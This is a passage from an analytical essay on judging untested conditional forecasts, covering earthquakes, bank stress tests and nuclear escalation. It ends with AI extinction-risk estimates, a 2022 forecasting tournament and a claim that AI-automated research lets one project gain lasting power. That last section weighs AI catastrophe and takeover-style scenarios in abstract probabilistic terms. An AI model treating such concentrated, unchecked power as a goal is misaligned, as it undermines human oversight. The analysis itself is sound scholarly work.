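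They also suggest asking the players in a war game to estimate the chance of escalation as they play. Researchers could go further by asking experts to predict what the teams will do, then scoring the predictions against what happens. They could repeat this test as often as people are willing to play. If an expert couldn't predict how 29 teams of officials would behave in a simulated crisis, there would be little reason to trust that expert's prediction of how one president would behave in a real one. Success would be weaker evidence, because nothing is at stake for the players in a game.

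## What the cases share and where they differ

The seven cases so far differ most in how often the trigger has occurred, and so in how much anyone has learned from it.

| Case | Trigger so far | Substitute evidence | Verdict | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic gaps | More than 40 large Pacific earthquakes in the first ten years, but any one gap may take a century or more to break | Many gaps pooled | Published forecasts refuted | Supporters dropped fixed segments and gave no new probabilities |
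| Parkfield | Once, in 2004 | Earlier earthquakes on the same section | Place and size right; date, direction and foreshock wrong | Wider windows and more adjustable numbers |
| Short-term forecasts and Japan's advisories | Hundreds of moderate earthquakes; two advisories in northern Japan | Small earthquakes; the worldwide record of large ones | Useful for moderate earthquakes; the 1 percent figure almost untested in Japan | The official figure has stayed at about 1 percent |
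| Stress tests | One nationwide crash in American house prices; 43 banking crises in 30 countries | A regional crash in the 1980s; loans from ordinary years; each country's worst past shock | Too few defaults predicted; most scenarios too mild | Harsher yearly scenarios, and models open to comment |
| SRISK and CoVaR | The crisis of 2008 | Ordinary trading days; eight old panics in New York | SRISK ranked banks fairly well; both gave poor warning of panics | Researchers changed the settings between drafts |
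| Theories of escalation | Never between nuclear-armed countries | Japan in 1945, crises that stopped, gas warfare | Untriggered | Strategists still argue over versions from the 1960s and 1980s |
| War games and expert probabilities | Never | Players' decisions and experts' judgement | Untriggered, but at least one expert was wrong by ten orders of magnitude | Repeated games with random assignment; advice to round to powers of ten |

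When a forecast failed, its supporters usually loosened the theory and kept it. Some people kept using the theory unchanged. Rong and colleagues counted at least 99 papers between 1995 and May 2003 that mentioned seismic gaps in their keywords or abstracts, and most accepted the hypothesis without addressing its conflict with the Pacific record. Loosening a theory can be the right response if the original was too confident, but the earlier tests apply only to the original, so the revised version needs its own test record.

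### When substitute evidence carries over

Evidence from small events applies to large ones when the same mechanism produces both. Faults break in much the same way at magnitude 2 and magnitude 5, so HKJ could forecast moderate earthquakes from tiny ones. However, the Kaikōura results suggest that forecasts can rank differently for large earthquakes.

Bank panics have no small version of this kind. In an ordinary year a few borrowers default and nearly all depositors keep their money in the bank, so we would learn little about runs from even a hundred such years. Ball's theory of escalation also has a threshold, so a war that stopped after one or two detonations would be poor evidence about what would happen at the fiftieth.

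Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) suggest in *Probing the Improbable* that if a theory gives probabilities for small, common disasters as well as for the rare one, researchers can compare its probabilities for the common ones with the record. Failing this check is more informative than passing it. Suppose a theory that will hold up in a real disaster has a 95 percent chance of passing, and one that won't has a 60 percent chance. A pass then favours the theory by only 1.6 to 1, but a failure counts against it by 8 to 1. Many bad theories pass because a mechanism that starts only in a disaster leaves no trace in ordinary years. OFHEO's equations were failing a check like this in the years before the crash.

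Old evidence or evidence from elsewhere can be better than recent local evidence if the mechanism is the same. For example, the worldwide record of large earthquakes is a much better guide to Japan's 1 percent figure than two quiet weeks in Japan. But a pattern that appears in two places won't necessarily help with forecasting in both. Pasupuleti (2026), in *Pre-Seismic Quiescence Detected by K–R Critical Slowing-Down Indicators*, found similar changes before past large earthquakes in Japan and Chile, but a forecast based on those changes did no better than chance in Chile.

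Substitute evidence loses its value faster when people change their behaviour because of the theory. Brownlees and colleagues trace this through the history of American banking. Before the Civil War, banks raised money by issuing banknotes, and the quality of the state bonds backing the notes showed which banks were risky. Congress then set strict rules for what could back the notes. This made the notes safer but less profitable, so banks turned to uninsured deposits, and reliance on deposits became the better sign of a fragile bank. After the government insured deposits, banks moved to the short-term borrowing and off-balance-sheet business that collapsed in 2008. A supervisor who had learned which banks failed in one period would have watched the wrong figure in the next.

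SRISK may be less vulnerable to this because it uses share prices. But bankers in old panics, such as that of 1907, weren't trying to lower their SRISK scores, so those panics can't show how well it would work if supervisors based capital requirements on it and banks did try.

In nuclear strategy, belief in a theory can affect both whether the trigger occurs and what happens next. Such beliefs can change within a few years, as the answers of Kahn's audiences did. A war game from 1983 may therefore be a poor guide to how leaders would act today, even if it was a good guide at the time.

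### Where, when and how large

When the trigger did occur, forecasters had usually been better at identifying the place, or the most exposed banks, than at predicting the date or the damage. The Parkfield earthquake broke the expected section almost 12 years late. The Mandalay earthquake broke a known gap but ran far beyond it. SRISK was better at ranking banks than at predicting the timing of panics or the size of the shortfalls. Bakun and colleagues concluded from Parkfield that reliable short-term prediction was not yet possible and that researchers should work on predicting the strength and location of damaging shaking.

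Place and exposure are easier to predict than dates partly because they depend on things that last, such as a fault or a large debt, while the date can depend on a small event that nobody notices beforehand. But a null hypothesis based on a simple rule can use these lasting things too. Earthquakes mostly strike where they have struck before, and size alone ranked the New York banks about as well as SRISK did when researchers analyzed each panic separately. The null hypothesis therefore accounts for some of a theory's success in predicting the place.

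The maps of seismic gaps don't fit the pattern, because the zones they marked as most dangerous were the least likely to break. This may be because a gap map is a forecast of timing. The red and green zones differed mainly in how long ago they had last broken, not in how often they break over the centuries. This explanation comes after the fact, so it deserves the same suspicion as any other attempt to save a failed theory. Fixed maps, which ignore the time since the last earthquake, give it some support. One of them, HKJ, has outperformed the other fixed maps for California for 15 years.

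Next-day forecasts for California seem to contradict the pattern more directly. Bayona, Serafini and colleagues (2026) focused on 21 models in *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*. About 95 percent of these models forecast an acceptable total number of earthquakes, and about as many forecast acceptable magnitudes, but only 15 passed the test of location.

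Some of these tests were harder than others. When Bayona and colleagues assumed that earthquake counts follow a Poisson distribution, only two models passed the number test. All but one passed once the test allowed for the greater variation that clustering causes. The location test checked forecasts of which squares, each about 10 kilometres across, would have earthquakes, so a model could be wrong in more ways.

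A model can also forecast the total over several years well without giving useful warning of when a sequence will start. One model forecast 254 earthquakes over about eight years, and 246 occurred. But every model's forecast was too low on the days when four major sequences began. In the two weeks after most of these starts, more than 80 percent of the models matched the daily counts.

Parkfield is an exception on size, because the earthquake had the expected magnitude of 6.0. However, Harris and Arrowsmith report that the slip-predictable model, in which a longer wait leads to a larger slip, implied much more slip and a larger earthquake after 38 years than actually occurred.

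Rankings of banks have also failed, as when SRISK missed Citigroup and AIG before the crisis. With so many exceptions, the pattern is only a rough tendency. Its most consistent feature is that theories failed to predict when the first large event would come, which does little to undermine a conditional theory. Errors about size matter more, especially for a stress test.

Most of the errors in size were underestimates. Mortgage defaults, the shortfalls in old panics and the number of earthquakes on the first day of a California sequence were all higher than predicted. Selection explains some of this, since people study a disaster more closely when it turns out worse than expected. A few errors were overestimates, including those of the slip-predictable model and the improved mortgage equations.

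### When the model itself is wrong

If a model gives a very small probability, most of the actual risk may come from the chance that the model is wrong. Ord and colleagues write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a million. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is wrong, and that the risk in that case is one in a thousand:

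0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

The total is about 11 in a million, of which 10 come from doubt about the model. The same doubt hardly matters for a larger risk, since it changes a forecast of 10 percent to 9.9 percent.

The chance that an argument is wrong matters most when the probability it gives is tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a 2017 legal analysis, reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at Oxford of probabilities below 10^-40. With the doubts used above, the total would be 10 in a million, and it would stay the same if his figure were 10^40 times smaller. Physicists might fairly reply that those doubts are far too large for their subject. But even if the argument had only a one in a million chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case was also one in a million, the total would be 10^-12, which is 10^28 times as large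 as 10^-40.

Ord and colleagues use retractions to gauge how often arguments are flawed. They cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

The flaw can be in the theory, in the model built from it or in the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the physics of his day did not include radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out lithium-7's contribution, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. If the theory, the model and the calculation each have a 99 percent chance of being good enough, given that the earlier ones are, there is a 97 percent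 chance that all three are.

Longer arguments have more places to go wrong. One safety analysis for an American particle collider used about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion a year. Even if the chance of an error at each step were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the analysis didn't account for the problem with using survival as evidence. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower. A safety argument can be flawed even when the risk is low, which is why the formula has a separate term for the risk if the argument is wrong.

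The seven cases suggest that there is more reason to doubt theories about banks and wars than theories in particle physics. Someone who in 2002 allowed a 10 percent chance that OFHEO's test was wrong, and a 10 percent chance that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would become insolvent if it was, would have put the risk of insolvency at about 1 percent instead of "effectively zero". The lowest Carnegie estimate of the chance of all-out war was below 1 in 800 billion billion. Allowing a one in a thousand chance that the method behind it was wrong, and a one in a thousand chance of war if it was, would raise the estimate to about one in a million.

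The correction applies to pessimists too. Suppose someone's reasoning implies a 99.9 percent chance that first use would lead to all-out war. If they see a 5 percent chance that the reasoning is wrong, and an even chance of all-out war in that case, their overall estimate should be about 97 percent.

The formula's weak point is P(X | not A), which Ord and colleagues agree is very hard to estimate. If the risk under a wrong model is one in ten instead of one in a thousand, the total in the first example rises from 11 in a million to about one in a thousand. The formula can therefore show that a tiny estimate is too low without giving the correct one.

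Independent arguments for the same conclusion reduce doubt about it. Mangano and a colleague gave three arguments that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider, the particle collider near Geneva, would be harmless, each meant to hold if the ones before it failed. The last was that dense stars have survived collisions that would have produced the same black holes. If each argument had a 1 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, all three would fail only one time in a million. Before 2008 most countries' stress tests also agreed, but they relied on the same kinds of assumptions, so their agreement was much weaker evidence.

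### When every model is wrong

Forecasters often allow for uncertainty by using several models, but the models can share a mistake. Marzocchi and Jordan (2014), in *Testing for Ontological Errors in Probabilistic Forecasting Models of Natural Systems*, call such a mistake an ontological error and propose a way to test for it. Researchers first choose a set of past and future events whose order they think doesn't matter. They might mark each year at one river gauge 1 if the river rises above a certain height and 0 if it doesn't.

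Each model then gives a frequency for the 1s. Marzocchi and Montanari (2026) describe how to fit a curve to these frequencies. The curve is narrow if the models agree and wide if they don't, and it shows the range where the true frequency should be if the set of models is adequate. If the observed frequency falls well outside that range, something the models share is wrong.

For example, suppose five models put the yearly chance of a flood at between 1 and 4 percent, and 12 floods occur in the next hundred years. A scoring rule would still rank one of them first. But even the model with the highest figure gives 12 or more floods less than one chance in a thousand, so the researchers need a new model.

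This test works only if forecasters keep the models' figures separate. Marzocchi and Montanari point out that a forecast of 15 percent, on its own, doesn't show whether the models agreed or gave wildly different figures that were then averaged. An average is still useful for a single decision, as with the two figures for the Nankai Trough. But some decisions also require the range, and designers of nuclear power plants usually work from its high end.

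The test also needs plenty of data that the modellers haven't already used. *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations* finds that simulated shaking can exceed a map's forecast much more or less often than expected, even when the map's assumptions are right. Each area has only one real history, so it is hard to tell whether a mismatch is due to chance or to a flawed map. Telling the two apart is easier for large or active areas, which is also why the critics of the gap hypothesis pooled data from the whole Pacific.

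Researchers still have to judge which events are similar enough to compare. Yearly records from a river gauge may be comparable until someone builds a dam upstream. Banking crises are less comparable, because each one leads to new rules and then to new ways around them. There is no series of events to compare for the first use of a nuclear weapon, and Marzocchi and Montanari accept that with few or no data, experts can assess a forecast only in principle. Researchers could still test a set of escalation theories on more common events, such as how often governments raise their nuclear alert level in a crisis. If the observed frequency fell outside the range of the theories' predictions, that would be a good reason to distrust what they imply about later steps in an escalation.

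### Three fields and a fourth

The three fields were chosen partly for their instructive failures, and their lessons on timing and size mostly prove little about AI. The seven cases provide fewer than seven independent pieces of evidence, because the gap and Parkfield forecasts share assumptions, and much of the evidence about stress tests and SRISK comes from the same crisis. Successful theories also attract less attention than failed ones, and among the seven cases the aftershock forecasts come closest to being a success.

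Even if the three fields are independent and all share some tendency, as few as 37 percent of similar fields might have it, at the 95 percent confidence level. If the share were 37 percent, three fields picked at random would all have the tendency about 5 percent of the time (0.37^3 ≈ 0.05). Applying the tendency to AI would also require showing that AI is like the other three fields.

Other lessons don't depend on how the fields were chosen. If two theories give the same probability to a quiet period, the quiet period can't favour either of them. That is a matter of arithmetic, and so is the correction for a wrong model. A single case can also refute a general claim. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed their test every quarter until they failed, which shows that a record like that doesn't guarantee safety.

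The lessons on timing and size are also substitute evidence, so they apply to a new field only under the same conditions as any other substitute. Someone who expects forecasters there to underestimate the damage too should name a cause of the earlier underestimates, such as equations fitted only to ordinary years, and show that it is present in the new field.

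## Untested conditional claims about advanced AI

Some researchers think that if AI systems become far more capable than people, they could cause a catastrophe or even human extinction. There are no past cases to count, so officials often rely on forecasters, who give probabilities such as 3 percent by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't act on such figures.

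An insurer can justify its estimate of a driver's chance of an accident by counting accidents among similar drivers, a group called a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI catastrophe has no useful reference class. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers, but none of these shows whether anyone can build an AI far more capable than humans, or whether humans would lose control of it.

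A well-tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, much as seismologists do with the Gutenberg-Richter relation. Some people have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming it would do about as many computations as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption much shakier than those about asteroids, and it is irrelevant to whether people would lose control of the AI.

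The remaining reason to believe a forecast is the forecaster's record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor object that if someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it, because skill at predicting elections doesn't necessarily carry over to predicting alien landings.

### How many forecasts it would take

They also argue that no realistic track record could show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. Imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event on their lists. One always reports it. The other reports 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million, and otherwise reports the true probability. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and the two lists contain different events.

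The forecasters behave differently only on events with a true probability below 1 percent, which make up one in a hundred. On those, the cautious forecaster's logarithmic score is worse by about 0.0025 on average, using natural logarithms. Over the whole list, that comes to 0.000025 per event. Luck typically moves the score for a single event by about 0.5. Its effect on the average shrinks with the square root of the number of events, so it takes about 400 million events for luck to become as small as the difference in skill. Narayanan and Kapoor use a rougher formula that depends only on the 1 percent floor:

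number of forecasts ≈ 1 / 0.01^4 = 100,000,000

With the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, the power is six instead of four, and the answer is a trillion. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare risks.

But the number is so large mainly because the two forecasters have different lists. If they forecast the same events, they get identical scores on 99 percent of them, so most of the luck cancels out and about 100,000 forecasts are enough. Checking only the events to which the cautious forecaster gave 1 percent is quicker still. Out of 1,100 such events, that forecaster expects 11 to happen, but on average only five or six will. If the true probabilities are closer to one in a million, 300 events are enough, because if each had a 1 percent chance, there would be only a 5 percent chance that none of them happened. Rong and colleagues showed in much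 the same way that Nishenko's earthquake forecast was overconfident, by pooling 98 zones.

A forecaster could therefore build a record on a few hundred rare events, but these would be events such as bank failures and large earthquakes. Someone who judged those well might still exaggerate the danger from AI. The lack of events comparable to those predicted for AI is a much more serious problem than the arithmetic of scoring.

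Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts of AI catastrophe are too high. They plausibly argue that people who worry about AI are more likely to study it. They also argue that an unsure forecaster may choose a high figure because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says zero and is wrong. This second argument is weaker because, as they say in a footnote, the best answer for an unsure forecaster is the average of the possible values. Someone torn equally between one in a million and 1 percent should say about 0.5 percent.

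### Why state a probability anyway

Supporters of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give a probability still rely on one. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, recommend policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", which one reader could take to mean one in a thousand and another one in a billion. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A commenter on their essay objected that the same uncertainty applies to this claim, so they shouldn't be confident about it either. The objection is fair, because the claim about restrictions is as untested as the claims Narayanan and Kapoor criticise.

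People who state their beliefs as probabilities can also see which events would change their minds. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent and another at one in a million. The first gives a 40 percent chance that AI agents will black out a national power grid within five years, and the second gives 1 percent. Such a blackout would favour the first person's view of AI by 40 to 1, while five years without one would favour the second person's by about 1.7 to 1. This helps with the question of extinction only if their views on extinction led to those forecasts, as the engineers' views led to their predictions of seepage at three metres.

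Changes in forecasts of unusual events can also be useful. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. But Russia had been massing troops on the border, and nobody knows whether such clear signs would precede an AI catastrophe.

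Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of numbers that nobody can explain. They think forecasts of milestones, such as AI's effect on jobs, can inform policy, and they accept that companies may find forecasts of catastrophe useful. It is reasonable to demand that governments explain the numbers they act on, but waiting for a well-founded probability is also a choice, and a government may have to decide whether to act before one exists.

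### The tournament of 2022

The largest attempt to collect such probabilities was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, its four stages encouraged participants to forecast accurately and to give arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

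The median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. Each group was also divided. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, and a quarter said 0.25 percent or less. Few participants changed their minds, despite months of argument and payments for persuading others. Samotsvety, another group of skilled forecasters, gave figures very different from the superforecasters'. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* thought these two groups would probably disagree even if they answered the same question.

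How a question is asked can affect the answer even more than who answers it. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a survey in which the institute asked college graduates for the chance of extinction from AI as a percentage. The median was 2 percent. In a follow-up, the institute first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. The two medians differ by a factor of 600,000, so at least one is wrong by a factor of almost 800. Trained forecasters may be harder to sway, but this discrepancy is a good reason not to treat the graduates' 2 percent as a measurement.

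By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual outcomes. The first three rows cover standard tests of language models in competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
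|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four outcomes depend on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to a single event that favours the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If they were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. On climate technology, experts were further off than superforecasters. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

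Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation to prefer the superforecasters' figures, if any are used, because domain experts usually forecast less well. Individuals in both groups did no better than two simple predictions, that nothing would change and that current trends would continue. The median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

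The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the short-term questions with their views on AI and other long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. With only 38 questions, it could easily have missed a weak relationship, but the record so far gives an official no reason to prefer 3 percent to 0.38 percent. Someone who thinks the groups are equally likely to be right could average the two medians to get 1.7 percent, as with the two Nankai probabilities.

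A superforecaster may have given a low risk of extinction because powerful AI seemed far off or because it seemed easy to control. The errors about AI progress count against the first reason but have no bearing on the second. A single probability of extinction combines the chance that powerful AI is built with the chance that it then causes extinction, so nobody can tell which part the evidence has changed. Splitting the claim into separate premises makes this clear.

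### A lead that rivals cannot close

One widely discussed claim is that if AI comes to do most AI research, the leading project will gain a lead that rivals cannot close. A company would use its AI to build better AI, which would do research faster still. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that some safety experts fear an "intelligence explosion" of this kind. The newsletter The Rundown AI points out that companies can use new models internally before anyone else has them, which would give the leader a head start on each round of improvement.

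The claim requires a trigger and three further premises:

| Premise | Grade | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most AI research (the trigger) | Disputed | A measure of AI's share of the work, agreed beforehand |
| Progress speeds up greatly | Disputed | Several times the usual progress for a year, without a matching rise in computing power |
| The gains stay inside one project | Disputed | The closest rival's delay growing from months to years |
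| The lead becomes lasting power | Untriggered | A project with a very large lead, and years in which to watch it |

None of the four is refuted, and none has clear support, although there is good evidence about weaker versions of some of them.

**AI does most AI research.** AI is doing more of it. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. Success varies widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing complex code for running models. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's September figures show that more than half of the successful tasks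 lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

Whether this amounts to "most" depends on the measure. Kahn reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day of human work, which would make AI's share at least three quarters. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) says that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One can therefore say that the trigger has occurred if the measure is output, but not if it is work done without people. Nishenko left a similar ambiguity by not specifying how close an earthquake had to come to the characteristic magnitude.

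**Progress speeds up greatly.** Google reported in October that it had found no significant acceleration in its AI progress. Its internal measure of ability had risen steadily, and it attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. But in November the head of Google's AI laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

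Both statements could be true. AI might be contributing a large share of progress that would otherwise have slowed, or its effect might have grown since the report. An outside measure by the research group Epoch AI shows the best models improving at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. Its researchers also had more computing power, so The Rundown AI cautions that it is hard to say how much of the increase came from agents.

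A steady trend counts against some versions of this premise much more than others. Suppose someone who thought even partial automation would visibly speed up progress gave a steady trend a probability of 40 percent, while a sceptic gave it 90 percent. The likelihood ratio is 0.44, which lowers a credence of 55 percent in that version to 35 percent. Someone who expected the speed-up only when AI does nearly everything might have given a steady trend 85 percent. The ratio would then be 0.94, which would barely change the credence.

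There is a good reason to expect the effect to come late. If AI does part of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − AI's share of the work)

Research then goes twice as fast when AI does half the work, ten times as fast at 90 percent and a hundred times as fast at 99 percent. We could learn little about the last few percent from results at the halfway stage, just as we learn little about bank runs from ordinary years. But the speed-up might never come, even if the formula is right. If experiments on scarce chips take up a fifth of the time and AI can't shorten them, research can never go more than five times as fast.

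### How far behind the rivals are

**The gains stay inside one project.** Rivals have so far matched the leaders' public models within months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each one, he finds the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had an equal or higher score on a common index. The delays at release for five prominent models since 2024 were:

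| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On 3 December 2026 the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Its delay had grown by one day for each of the 29 days since its release, and it will keep growing until someone releases a better open model. A single measurement can therefore make rivals seem to be falling behind when they are only between releases.

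Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index. At 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress, so the gap looks larger in ability than in time. This may be because the best models improve in jumps. A rival can then match a model from four months ago and still be far below its replacement. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Some open models may have been tuned to the public questions, which would make Raschka's estimate too short as well.

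The measures also give different trends. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, but by Raschka's method R1 was further behind than Llama 3.1 had been the year before. Neither result is enough to show that leads are growing or shrinking.

Open models are also only a proxy for the leader's closest rivals, which may be other companies with closed models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives October scores on another index. Anthropic's best model scored 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, and the leading models from OpenAI and Google each scored 53. With four companies so close, it was hard to say that any one of them had kept its gains to itself.

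These figures show that rivals can match what a leader has released, but they don't refute the premise, which is about gains made after AI does most of the research. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a company with a large lead would have good reason to keep its best model private. Automation might also change how knowledge spreads. Today a rival can hire a researcher who knows how a method works, but it couldn't hire a competitor's AI. But automated researchers could help a rival rediscover the method quickly.

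The gap in ability can also grow while the delay in time stays the same. Suppose the leader reaches the point where AI does most of the research three months before its closest rival, and the leader then progresses ten times as fast as before. By the time the rival reaches that point, the leader has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. The rival then speeds up too, and if it follows the same path, it stays exactly three months behind, however fast both go.

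Faster research alone therefore doesn't lengthen the delay. To lengthen it, the leader needs an advantage at every stage, such as more chips, or has to use its three months to hold the rival back. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. A company could earn a lot from a permanent three-month lead, but rivals could still challenge it.

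**The lead becomes lasting power.** The leading AI project might turn a short lead into a lasting one by buying most of the world's chips, sabotaging rivals or persuading a government to restrict them. Rivals might respond by stealing its models or pooling their resources, and a government might take over the project. None of this has been properly tested, because nobody has yet seen a project with a large enough lead.

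The closest historical comparison is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The monopoly did not give the United States lasting control over the Soviet Union. But the United States chose not to use its bombs to stop the Soviet programme, and nuclear weapons can't design better weapons, so this one case is only weak evidence against the premise.

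### Multiplying the premises

The claim begins with "if", so its probability is the chance that the other three premises hold once AI does most AI research. The ranges here are illustrations, not estimates from data, and each one assumes that the premises before it are true:

| Premise | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress speeds up greatly | 30% | 55% | 80% |
| The gains stay inside one project | 20% | 40% | 60% |
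| The lead becomes lasting power | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| All three | 0.6% | 6.6% | 24% |

None of the ranges is extreme, yet the result varies by a factor of 40. To get the chance that all this will happen, a forecaster also has to multiply by the chance that AI will come to do most AI research. If that is 70 percent, the middle figure falls from 6.6 to 4.6 percent. People who argue about the claim often confuse the two figures, especially when one person is sure that the automation will happen and another isn't.

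Changing one premise while keeping the others at their middle values shows which one matters most:

| Premise changed | Result with its low value | Result with its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Progress speeds up greatly | 3.6% | 9.6% |
| The gains stay inside one project | 3.3% | 9.9% |
| The lead becomes lasting power | 2.2% | 11% |

The answer depends most on the premise about lasting power, which has the least evidence. Reports on research agents and delays between models can't narrow the range of answers much, no matter how many of these reports companies publish.

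The premises may be connected, as with the steps towards all-out nuclear war. titotal gives the example of the American forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump a 50 percent chance of surviving each. Trump won, and Silver had probably overlooked that a candidate who could survive the early stages was also more likely to survive the later ones.

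The same could be true of AI. Suppose there is a one in four chance that automated research turns out to be extremely powerful, in which case the three premises have probabilities of 90, 80 and 75 percent. Otherwise they have probabilities of 43, 27 and 15 percent. The averages are still about 55, 40 and 30 percent, but the chance that all three premises hold is about 15 percent, not the 6.6 percent we would get by multiplying the averages.

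The list of premises might be wrong, since a project could gain a lasting lead by some other route, such as a law that bans its rivals. If there is a 20 percent chance that the list is wrong, and a 10 percent chance of a lasting lead in that case, the low estimate rises from 0.6 to 2.5 percent and the high one falls from 24 to 21 percent.

### Too strong or too weak?

Sceptics can argue that this way of grading makes the claim look too strong. titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and thinks it humble to give Yellowstone a 5 percent chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Giving lasting power a 30 percent chance could be the same mistake, because not knowing a probability is no reason to put it near the middle of the scale.

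Sceptics can draw another argument from the earthquake forecasts, in which Nishenko's detailed theory did worse than a simple null hypothesis. The tournament's forecasters likewise did no better than extrapolating current trends would have. The equivalent null hypothesis for AI is that rivals will stay a few months behind, and it has fitted events well since 2024. Supporters of the claim can also put off a test indefinitely by moving its date or saying that AI doesn't yet do "most" of the research, just as supporters of seismic gaps dropped the parts of their theory that had failed.

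People who take the claim more seriously can argue that the same comparisons understate it. A fault that has behaved one way for a thousand years will probably continue to, but the record of rivals catching up covers less than three years, during which people did much of the research. Using that record to predict what happens after research is automated could repeat OFHEO's mistake of applying equations from ordinary years to a crash. Banks also looked healthiest just before the crisis, so a small gap between public models needn't be reassuring.

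They can add that most of the errors about size in the other fields were underestimates, and that the tournament's forecasters underestimated AI too. The cause may be similar, since both groups relied on data from a calmer period. Splitting a claim into steps also tends to produce a low probability, as Silver found, particularly if people leave out other routes to the same result. The lack of a runaway lead isn't evidence against the claim if both sides expected none before AI took over most of the research.

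The sceptics have better evidence on whether gains stay inside one project, because rivals have repeatedly caught up with public models and faster research doesn't by itself make them take longer to catch up. Their opponents have a good case on the speed-up, since simple arithmetic shows how it could stay small until late in the process. Neither side has much more than analogies on lasting power. Nuclear strategy gives reason to avoid confidence in either direction, because the Carnegie participants often favoured one path to all-out war but couldn't agree on which.

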